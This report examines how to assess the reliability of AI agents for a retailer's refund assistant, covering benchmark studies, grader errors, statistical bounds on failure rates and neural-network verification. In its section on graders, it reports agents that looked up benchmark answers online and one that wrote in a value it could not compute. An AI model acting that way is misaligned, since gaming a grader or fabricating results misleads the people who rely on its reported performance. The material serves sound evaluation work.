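Benchmarks for agents usually report one accuracy figure from one run. To measure what this leaves out, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 tau-bench tasks, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database.

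Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the choice of words. Results still varied for reasons such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other users on the provider's servers.

The researchers then varied the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, paraphrased each task five times as a hurried person might write it, with abbreviations and typing errors. In other runs, the agent's tool calls had a 20% chance of meeting a fault such as a timeout or server error, or the tools returned dates and field names in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

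The main finding was that newer models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's confidence matches its results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists agents with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. The retailer cannot convert a reliability score of 0.87 into a failure rate, because the scores are not probabilities.

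**Consistency.** Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The erratic agent above has a true consistency of 0.64, but it would score about 0.71 on average in a test of five runs, because so few runs tend to overstate consistency. Nine of the 15 agents scored no higher than 0.71. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, largely because it failed so regularly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

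To measure how well agents handle paraphrased tasks, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. The dashboard gives ratios from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that customer-service tasks, like those in tau-bench, allow few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. This is mildly encouraging for a refund assistant. Some paraphrases may have changed the task, though. In one published example, the original asks about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, while the paraphrase asks about Paris, which removes a step.

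Most agents coped well with both faults and different formats. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults occurred. But in the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then return an error to the agent, so the fault test was gentle.

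**Confidence.** An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. A retailer would also want the assistant to be less confident about the refunds it gets wrong, so that a clerk could check them. Models have generally become better at this on tau-bench but not on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, the detailed plots show that setting aside low-confidence runs helped most models no more than setting aside runs at random.

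The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The share of tasks without any violation ranged from 67% to 99%, so even the best agent broke a rule in about 1 task in 100. On tau-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is one of the failures covered by the retailer's claim. The 1 in 100 figure can't be used to predict the refund assistant's failure rate, because it includes violations of rules unrelated to money and the tasks may be harder than an ordinary refund request. But the retailer has no reason from this result to assume that a good recent model's failure rate will be below 1 in 1,000.

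Twenty-six customer-service tasks are a small sample. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different harness might give quite different results. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's judgements of violations may be unreliable and that other people could reasonably choose different measures. They also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since some agents need a higher temperature to be accurate.

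Rabanser and colleagues have updated the results once. The earlier version covered models released up to January 2026, and Princeton University then added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The results do not cover GPT-6 Astra.

The update also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four outside readers independently noticed the mistake.

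### Whether capability will bring reliability

One objection to this research is that it measures a temporary problem. An agent that succeeds on every attempt at every task is automatically consistent, and it can state full confidence and always be right. If models keep improving, separate measures of reliability may become unnecessary.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user, as the erratic and steady agents do. Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to remain imperfect, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

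An agent's average accuracy can be used to calculate the possible range of its pass^8, the probability that it succeeds at a task in all eight attempts. For a given average accuracy, pass^8 is lowest if the agent has the same success rate on every task and highest if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
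|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.992 | 0.999 |

An average accuracy of 90% is little help in predicting whether a success will repeat, but an average of 99.9% is enough for most purposes. The objection therefore has some force for a narrow job such as handling refund requests. These do not become harder when researchers write harder benchmarks, and a future model might handle nearly all of them. But the average applies only to the tasks and wording used to measure it. An agent could score 99.9% on neatly written requests and much less on hurried ones. The retailer would need to measure accuracy on requests like its own, and 20 cases are far too few to establish a rate of 99.9%.

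### The harness is part of the result

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores under the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also depended on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does. Across the settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the harness with OpenAI's own features.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies because every model works through the same interface. The other harness shows what a model can do with features its provider designed.

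Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other causes confusion. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had published this comparison itself and corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8% in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The improvement is very large either way. The effort setting also matters to the retailer, because if the supplier used a higher setting at the meeting than it plans to pay for in service, the retailer saw a different configuration from the one it would be using.

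### Who or what decided that it succeeded

A run counts as a success when a grader marks it as one. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the result with an answer key, or another model. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, but consistency did not reliably improve. The agents also appeared better calibrated, since a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

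Grading errors matter more as the tolerated failure rate gets lower. Suppose the retailer checks 10,000 decisions that include 10 wrong payments, exactly 1 in 1,000. A grader that wrongly fails 1 in 100 correct decisions will report about 100 false failures. If it also misses half of the wrong payments, only 5 of the roughly 105 reported failures will be real. The other 5 wrong payments will be among the passes, so someone has to check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

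Graders that look only at the final answer can also reward cheating. *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that found a benchmark's page in a web search and took the answer from it. Another agent, built on DeepSeek V3, was supposed to reproduce a research result but wrote in a value when it could not process a file. When Princeton University audited its GAIA tests, it found that the correct answers were stored in a folder the agents could open, that file names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and that agents had often gone straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers fixed all three problems before publishing the final results.

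An agent's score depends on how the tester counts runs in which the agent looked up the answer. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks itself, looks up the answers to 20 and fails the other 20. Its score is 80% if the tester counts the looked-up answers as successes, 60% if the tester counts them as failures, and 75% (60 of 80) if the tester leaves those runs out. A supplier could quote any of these scores without stating a false number.

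A refund assistant is unlikely to find an answer key, but its supplier must similarly decide whether to count it as a success when the assistant passes a difficult request to a clerk. Pan, Hong and Xie would do so if the assistant has recognised that it lacks the information to decide. That is reasonable for a claim about wrong payments. But the supplier could then report a high success rate for an assistant that passed on half of all requests and saved the retailer much less work than expected.

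### Questions to ask at a demonstration

- **Where did these cases come from?** The audience should supply some of its own, including requests that the assistant ought to refuse.
- **How many times have you run them, and what happened each time?** The supplier should have records of every attempt, including rehearsals and restarted runs.
- **Can we run this one again?** Five repeats of one case can reveal an erratic assistant, although five successes would not rule one out.
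- **Can someone else type the request?** A person who doesn't know which phrases work should put it in their own words.
- **Is this exactly what we would receive?** The answer should cover the harness, the effort setting and the data sources as well as the model.
- **Is anyone helping?** An employee may be approving steps or correcting records out of sight.
- **What record shows that it worked?** For a refund, the audience should look at the payment record and at the steps before it, such as the identity check.
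- **Who decided what counts as correct, and when?** The definition should predate the run, and it should cover requests that the assistant hands to a person.
- **Can you show us a case that it gets wrong?** A supplier that has tested the assistant thoroughly will probably have several.

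## How many successes support a claimed failure rate

Suppose the 20 cases were a random sample of the shop's real requests, the assistant had one attempt at each, and the payment records confirm every refund. How low a failure rate the demonstration supports then depends almost entirely on the number of cases.

### The bound from a test without failures

If an assistant fails on a fraction f of requests, it succeeds on any one request with probability 1 − f. If the results are independent, meaning that one does not change the chances of another, it succeeds on all n requests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. An assistant that makes a wrong payment 1 time in 20 therefore has a 0.36 (0.95²⁰) chance of a perfect 20-request demonstration. In service it would make about 500 wrong payments a month.

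To decide which failure rates a perfect result makes implausible, statisticians pick a small probability, usually 5%. They then find the failure rate at which a perfect result would be that unlikely:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The resulting f is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments a month at that rate |
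|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 1,390 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 10 |

To support its limit of 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs about 2,995 requests without a wrong payment, which is nine days of the shop's traffic. Checking the payments is a lot of work, but it is feasible.

The 95% means that an assistant whose failure rate was at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test.

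A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable assistants. An assistant that fails 1 time in 2,000 comfortably meets the claim but has only a 22% chance of handling 2,995 requests without a failure, and even one that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 26% chance of being rejected. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer acceptable assistants. With about 7,750 requests and up to three failures allowed, an assistant at the claimed limit still has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance rises to 46% for the assistant that fails 1 time in 2,000 and 99% for the one that fails 1 time in 10,000.

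### Testing again after a failure

If the assistant makes one wrong payment in its 2,995 requests, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. To bring the bound back down to 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs 4,742 requests in total, with no second failure. With two failures, it needs about 6,290 in total.

When software fails during a test, someone will usually want to repair the fault before testing continues. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its owner offered to show, at 99% confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed in any of them, the regulator would insist on a repair. One suggestion was to treat the repaired software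 as new and repeat the same test, which looks strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright point out that starting a new test after a failure also discards evidence against the software. An early failure suggests that the software is poor, but the result of the second test leaves it out. If the same test is repeated enough times, the software will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody repairs anything.

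Their alternative counts every test from the beginning. The software needs 4,602 tests in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. Their method gives totals one lower than the classical calculation. If the software fails once, on the 1,000th test, it needs 5,635 more successes. If that failure comes on the 4,602nd test, it needs 2,033 more. At the retailer's 95% confidence, a single wrong payment would require 4,242 further successes if it came on request 500, and 1,842 if it came on request 2,900.

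This rule assumes that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright do not assume that a successful repair lowers the rate, because faults differ enormously in how much they contribute to it, and the one removed may have contributed almost nothing. They acknowledge that a repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, which their calculation ignores. This omission is serious for the refund assistant, because a sentence added to its instructions to fix one kind of refund can cause errors in others.

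The extra chances also raise the risk of accepting an assistant that fails too often. An assistant that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the retailer's first test and a further 2.6% chance of passing after one failure, or 7.6% in total. A retailer can keep this risk at 5% by fixing the number of requests and the number of permitted failures in advance.

### From a rate to a forecast

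The retailer cares less about the failure rate itself than about what will happen over the next three months. An upper bound does not directly predict this, because it does not specify how far below the bound the true rate lies or how bad things are if the bound is wrong.

Bayesian statistics gives a direct forecast, but it needs a starting point called a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, Bayes' theorem gives each rate f a weight of (n + 1)(1 − f)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of m further successes over these weights gives

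chance of m more successes = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After the 20 successes at the demonstration, the chance that the next request also succeeds is 21/22, or 95%. The chance that the next 20 all succeed is only 51%, and the chance that the next 1,000 all succeed is 2%. After 3,000 successes, the chance of no failure is 75% for the next 1,000 requests and 23% for the next 10,000. A team that releases software in stages can use such forecasts to decide how large the next stage should be.

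In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state the same result in terms of time. After any period without failure, someone who began with no knowledge has a 50:50 chance of seeing another failure-free period of the same length. After a failure-free month, for example, they have an even chance of seeing a second one and a much lower chance of seeing a failure-free year.

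These forecasts are more pessimistic than the retailer needs, because its claim permits some wrong payments. After 3,000 successes, the chance of no wrong payments in the next 30,000 requests is 9%. The claim requires only that there be fewer than 30, and the chance of that is about 94%. A supplier and a critic could each quote a different one of these figures from the same test.

For a reactor, where a single failure matters, Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a forecast. They chose a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 emergencies, which 4,602 failure-free tests would just satisfy. After one failure, the total needed rises to 9,229, compared with 6,635 under the rule based on a bound. Even if the failure comes on the last of the 4,602 tests, another 4,627 are needed, more than in the original run. The forecast requires more tests after a failure because it depends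 on how high the failure rate might be if it exceeds the bound. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a bound held with 99% confidence as the true rate.

### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of 3/n shows why testing cannot support very demanding claims. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software that has a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

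Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. Software usually improves as developers find and repair its faults, and these models extend that trend to predict how often the software will fail after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to failure data from an experimental program. The developers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

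Testing reveals frequent faults first, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the one before. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

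A trend is also weak evidence for safety because the latest software change may have broken it, and a model fitted to the trend would not reflect this until the next failure. For this reason, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, advise against using growth models to decide whether a car is safe. They applied such models to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars, in which human drivers had taken over control 528 times. The models did give a useful estimate that the next takeover would come after 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

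Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software before it entered service. They found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good development methods and a record of successful products, helped but left a gap of several orders of magnitude.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers looked back at their work and found that its main message still held, although faster computers had made much longer tests practical. With millions of simulated tests, the main source of doubt may be the simulator and the grader rather than the number of tests. The researchers also corrected a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, beyond which no claim was possible. They had proposed no such figure, because the limit depends on the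 system, the budget and the evidence available.

Automated testing can move the limit a long way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test set-up for a control algorithm already in service. The set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including the check of each result. A claim of 1 failure in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests, which one core could finish in four hours.

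The refund assistant lies between these cases. Testing its limit of 1 in 1,000 takes only thousands of requests. But if the retailer also wanted to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 request in a million leads to a payment of several thousand pounds, it would need about 3 million requests without such a payment, which is as many as the shop receives in 25 years. Simulated requests would come faster, but someone would have to show that they resemble real ones and that the grader never overlooks a bad payment.

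### Starting from partial knowledge

The uniform prior gives the assistant only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the claim before the first test, because only a thousandth of the possible failure rates lie below the limit. A retailer that has studied the supplier's work may have reason to be less pessimistic. It would then need its own prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. When the data contain few or no failures, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the result.

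*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced a way around this problem that is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the belief he can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief. For the refund assistant, the method has three steps.

1. **State a partial belief.** Suppose the supplier aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit. The retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier achieved it and has no further opinion.
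2. **Find the worst prior that fits.** The belief leaves open how each half of the probability is spread. The worst case puts the good half at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate it allows, where a clean test is least likely. It puts the bad half just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the assistant has its best chance of passing anyway.
3. **Update with the test results.** An assistant at 1 in 10,000 has a 72% chance of getting through 3,270 requests without a failure, and one at 1 in 1,000 has a 3.8% chance. If the test is clean, the probability that the claim is true is at least 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.038), or 95%.

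In general, if c is the belief before testing, G the supplier's goal and L the limit in the claim, then after n successes

confidence = c(1 − G)ⁿ / [c(1 − G)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

This is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the stated belief can produce. The number of requests needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on c.

| Belief before testing that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or better | Failure-free requests needed |
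|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | about 5,710 |

The classical figure of 2,995 falls inside this range, so the conservative method can ask for fewer tests or for more.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had used the classical method to calculate that a self-driving fleet must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues assumed a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. They found that 69 million miles were enough with 90% prior confidence that the car had met this goal, but that the fleet needed 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

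A single failure removes much of this advantage. For a stricter limit of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles, the formula requires about 186 million miles if none occurs and prior confidence is 90%. With one fatal accident, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.88 billion miles, about 20 times as many. The requirement grows because the worst prior is now one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfectly safe, so an accident is strong evidence that the car misses the goal. The assessor can limit the increase by stating the lowest failure rate he thinks possible. If the retailer believes that no such assistant could have a failure rate below 1 in a million, one wrong payment raises the requirement at 50% prior belief from 3,270 requests to about 9,860.

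The method also limits how low a failure rate the retailer can claim. If the retailer's only stated belief is about a goal of 1 in 10,000, no number of successes will support a claim of 1 in 20,000, because that belief gives no basis for distinguishing the two rates.

### What could justify the starting belief

The number of requests falls from 5,710 to 830 only because of what the retailer believed before the test. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the test only has to raise them to 19 to 1. A starting belief of 95% already means odds of 19 to 1, so the formula requires no tests. The starting belief therefore needs as much scrutiny as the test.

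*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests three sources that such a belief could come from. One is the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their developers intended. Another is simulation, as far as the assessor trusts it. The most promising is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They cannot do this for the learned parts, whose design nobody can prove correct. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the problem of justifying a belief strong enough for the levels of safety that self-driving cars need.

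For the refund assistant, conventional code could refuse any payment that exceeds the purchase price or goes to an account other than the one that paid. A programmer can check such code, so the retailer could start with a strong belief that wrong amounts and wrong recipients will be rare. The code offers no similar support where the model must judge whether the rules exclude a purchase. The retailer might therefore divide its claim by type of error and use most of its tests on excluded purchases.

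The supplier may offer its record at other shops instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n products have all succeeded, someone with no prior knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. If four shops had all succeeded, the probability for a fifth would be 5/6, or 83%. But the calculation assumes that the fifth shop is similar to the first four, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. Each earlier success also needs evidence. To show by tests alone that its assistant failed less than 1 time in 10,000, each shop would have needed about 30,000 checked refunds without an error.

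Published results for language-model agents give little support for a high starting belief. The best agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke a rule in about 1 task in 100, so a retailer that claims 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should be able to explain why its assistant would do so much better. The retailer should also write down its belief before the test and must not count the same evidence twice. If the supplier's own 1,000 test cases persuaded the retailer to start at 50%, the retailer cannot count them again among the 3,270.

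### When requests are not independent or typical

All these calculations assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, that each request is independent of the others, and that the grader is always right. Bishop and colleagues state the first and third assumptions as conditions of the standard result and note that, in practice, an assessor will never be certain that they hold.

The natural way to get representative requests is to draw them at random from real traffic. If testers have to construct the cases, they can follow the method used in the reactor study. Its testers listed types of emergency, such as a broken pipe, chose a type with the probability it would have in operation, and then chose details such as the size and position of the break. The retailer could choose among damaged goods, late deliveries and unwanted gifts in the same way, using shares from its own records. A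 supplier that writes 100 requests and has a model produce 30 versions of each has 3,000 requests. But if all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the test provides only about as much evidence as 100 independent requests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt that tests are independent. Their model uses the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another. Tests are independent if the two are equal, but successes and failures come in runs if the second is higher. At the extreme, every test gives the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are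 ten or ten million.

That extreme can arise if the test cases are all easy in the same way or if a faulty grader misses every failure. In either case, further successes add no information about the failure rate.

When Salako and Zhao gave assessors a 5% suspicion of this kind, confidence in the system at first rose almost as fast as under independence, then levelled off and fell towards zero as the successes continued. A simplified calculation for the refund assistant shows why. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant fails 1 time in 10,000, a 5% chance that it fails 1 time in 1,000 and the test can detect the failures, and a 5% chance that it fails 1 time in 1,000 but the test cannot detect them.

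| Requests without a failure | Probability that the assistant is the good one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 47% |

Successes in the first 2,000 requests are mainly evidence against the ordinary bad assistant. After that, the only serious alternative to the good assistant is a faulty test, which would show no failures however many requests were run. Even the good assistant should have made about three wrong payments by request 30,000, so a perfect record at that point starts to suggest that the test is faulty.

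Confidence falls to zero only if the assessor assumes that even the good system sometimes fails. If the assessor thinks the system might be perfect, confidence levels off instead. That belief may be reasonable for a reactor shutdown program simple enough to be free of faults, but not for an application built on a language model.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to tests with failures. A few failures early in a long test can leave the assessor more confident in the end than none would. A failure among many successes proves that the test can reveal failures, which rules out the most extreme suspicion of dependence between outcomes. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after a great many more successes. If the assessor suspects dependence too strongly relative to his initial belief in the system,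 no amount of testing will help, and he should look for better evidence before starting.

In one of their examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 at 99% confidence if the tests are certain to be independent. Allowing a 0.35% chance that successes come in runs raises the bound to 1 in 10. These are worst-case figures, and with a smaller chance of runs or fewer tests, assuming independence introduces little error. But they suggest that after a few thousand requests without a failure, the retailer would learn more from checking the test than from extending it. For example, it could add made-up records of wrong payments and see whether the grader catches them.

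### Whether to use such numbers at all

Bishop and colleagues argue that software can have a failure probability because it is uncertain which circumstances will trigger a fault and when they will arise. Some engineers reject such probabilities altogether. An older objection was that software fails systematically, meaning that a faulty program goes wrong every time the same circumstances recur, so nothing about the failure seems random. This objection is even weaker for a language model, which can give different replies to the same request on different runs.

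A more practical objection is that demanding probabilities for design faults wastes effort and tempts people to believe the figures. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected firmly opposed such probabilities for these reasons. The calculations above give the critics some support, since a small, hard-to-justify change in the starting belief or in the suspicion of dependence can change the answer by a large factor.

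Others used the infeasibility results to defend existing practice, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of 1 failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify aircraft software by checking that its developers followed approved methods. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They saw little hard evidence of how much those methods reduce failures, and they argued that even choosing between two sets of methods requires judging which makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. In their view, a calculation that leaves an assessor with little confidence before release is working as intended.

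Leaving out the software's failure rate can also distort decisions. Ashmore describes a system that fails if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100 and C fails 1 time in 100,000. If the engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they will spend their money on C because it looks like the weak point. If they can justify only a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the software, the software and backup together fail about 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as C. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to direct the money properly.

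Bishop and colleagues recount how Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was licensed in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. The assessors then reviewed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler backup system without software could be relied on more heavily. The regulator accepted the software on that basis, using evidence about its design and development, and later tests supported the new figure with high confidence.

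A failure rate is useful for the refund assistant's ordinary wrong payments, because the limit is modest, requests are plentiful and someone can count the failures. The retailer should report the rate with the number of requests, how it chose them, who graded them and what it believed beforehand. The rate would be misleading if applied to a thief who discovers a wording that releases large payments. He doesn't draw his requests at random from the shop's past traffic, so thousands of successes with honest customers are very little evidence of how often he would succeed.

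## What a proof of correctness adds

A formal proof establishes that every behaviour of a mathematical description satisfies a stated property, as long as stated assumptions hold. A test checks one input, whereas a proof covers every input in a specified region (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). That region can include the requests an attacker would choose. If the description matches the software and the assumptions are true, the failure that the property rules out cannot happen. Otherwise, the software may still fail even if the proof is flawless.

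### The payment code

The retailer might ask for a proof that no payment exceeds the value of the order. Such a proof is easy, but the property allows two full refunds for one kettle, since neither payment exceeds the price. A better property is that the refunds for an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Suppose the payment function works as follows, where P is the price paid and R is the total refunded so far:

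1. Read P and R from the order record.
2. If R plus the requested amount is more than P, refuse.
3. Otherwise, send the payment and add the amount to R.

R starts at zero, which is no more than P. Each call either leaves R alone or raises it to a figure that step 2 has just found to be no more than P. So R cannot exceed P after any number of calls. The proof doesn't depend on the language model's behavior, so it holds whatever amount the model requests, even if a thief has taken complete control of the model's output.

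But R is only a number in a database, so the proof applies to actual money only if several assumptions hold. The function must finish one call before it starts another for the same order, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both read R as zero and both refund the full price. No other program may send refunds. The payment company must pay exactly once for each instruction, and the recorded price must be correct.

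Nobody can write a similar property for "the customer's complaint was justified", because the code receives only a message and perhaps a photograph and can't inspect the kettle. The retailer could substitute a condition the code can check, such as "the customer attached a photograph and an image classifier labelled it as damaged", and prove that no refund goes out unless that condition is met. A customer who deliberately broke the kettle could still meet it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty with harmful text in *BEAVER*. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any guarantee is relative to the check the tester chose.

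### Carrying bounds through a small network

Language models and most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A program can calculate what range of outputs a range of inputs could produce, even though there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

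Suppose a tiny network compares the price a customer states, s, with the price on record, r, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two units and one output:

a = max(0, s − r)

b = max(0, r − s)

score = a + b

The retailer wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1.5, because the code that reads it cannot handle anything higher. Since s − r lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This method, interval bound propagation, has not proved the property, because the range extends above 1.5, but it has not found a violation either.

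The true maximum is 1. For a to reach 1, s must be 1 and r must be 0, while b needs the reverse. The calculation treated a and b as if they could both be large at once. Splitting the range of s in half removes enough of this error:

| Range of s | Largest a | Largest b | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two halves cover every possible input, so the proof is finished. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, although it may answer "unknown". It is complete if it also always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Computing bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete.

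Better methods need fewer splits. CROWN, for example, writes each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which preserves some of the connection between a and b. But the number of cases can still double with each unit the program has to split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Memory is also a limit, since the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes before the program stores any bounds.

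### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare their verification programs, called verifiers, in an annual competition. In 2025, 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 verifiers and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found an input that violates it in the other 1,182.

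The problems vary widely. Parameters in the table below are the adjustable values that training sets.

| What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | For given ranges of positions and speeds, the advice meets stated rules |
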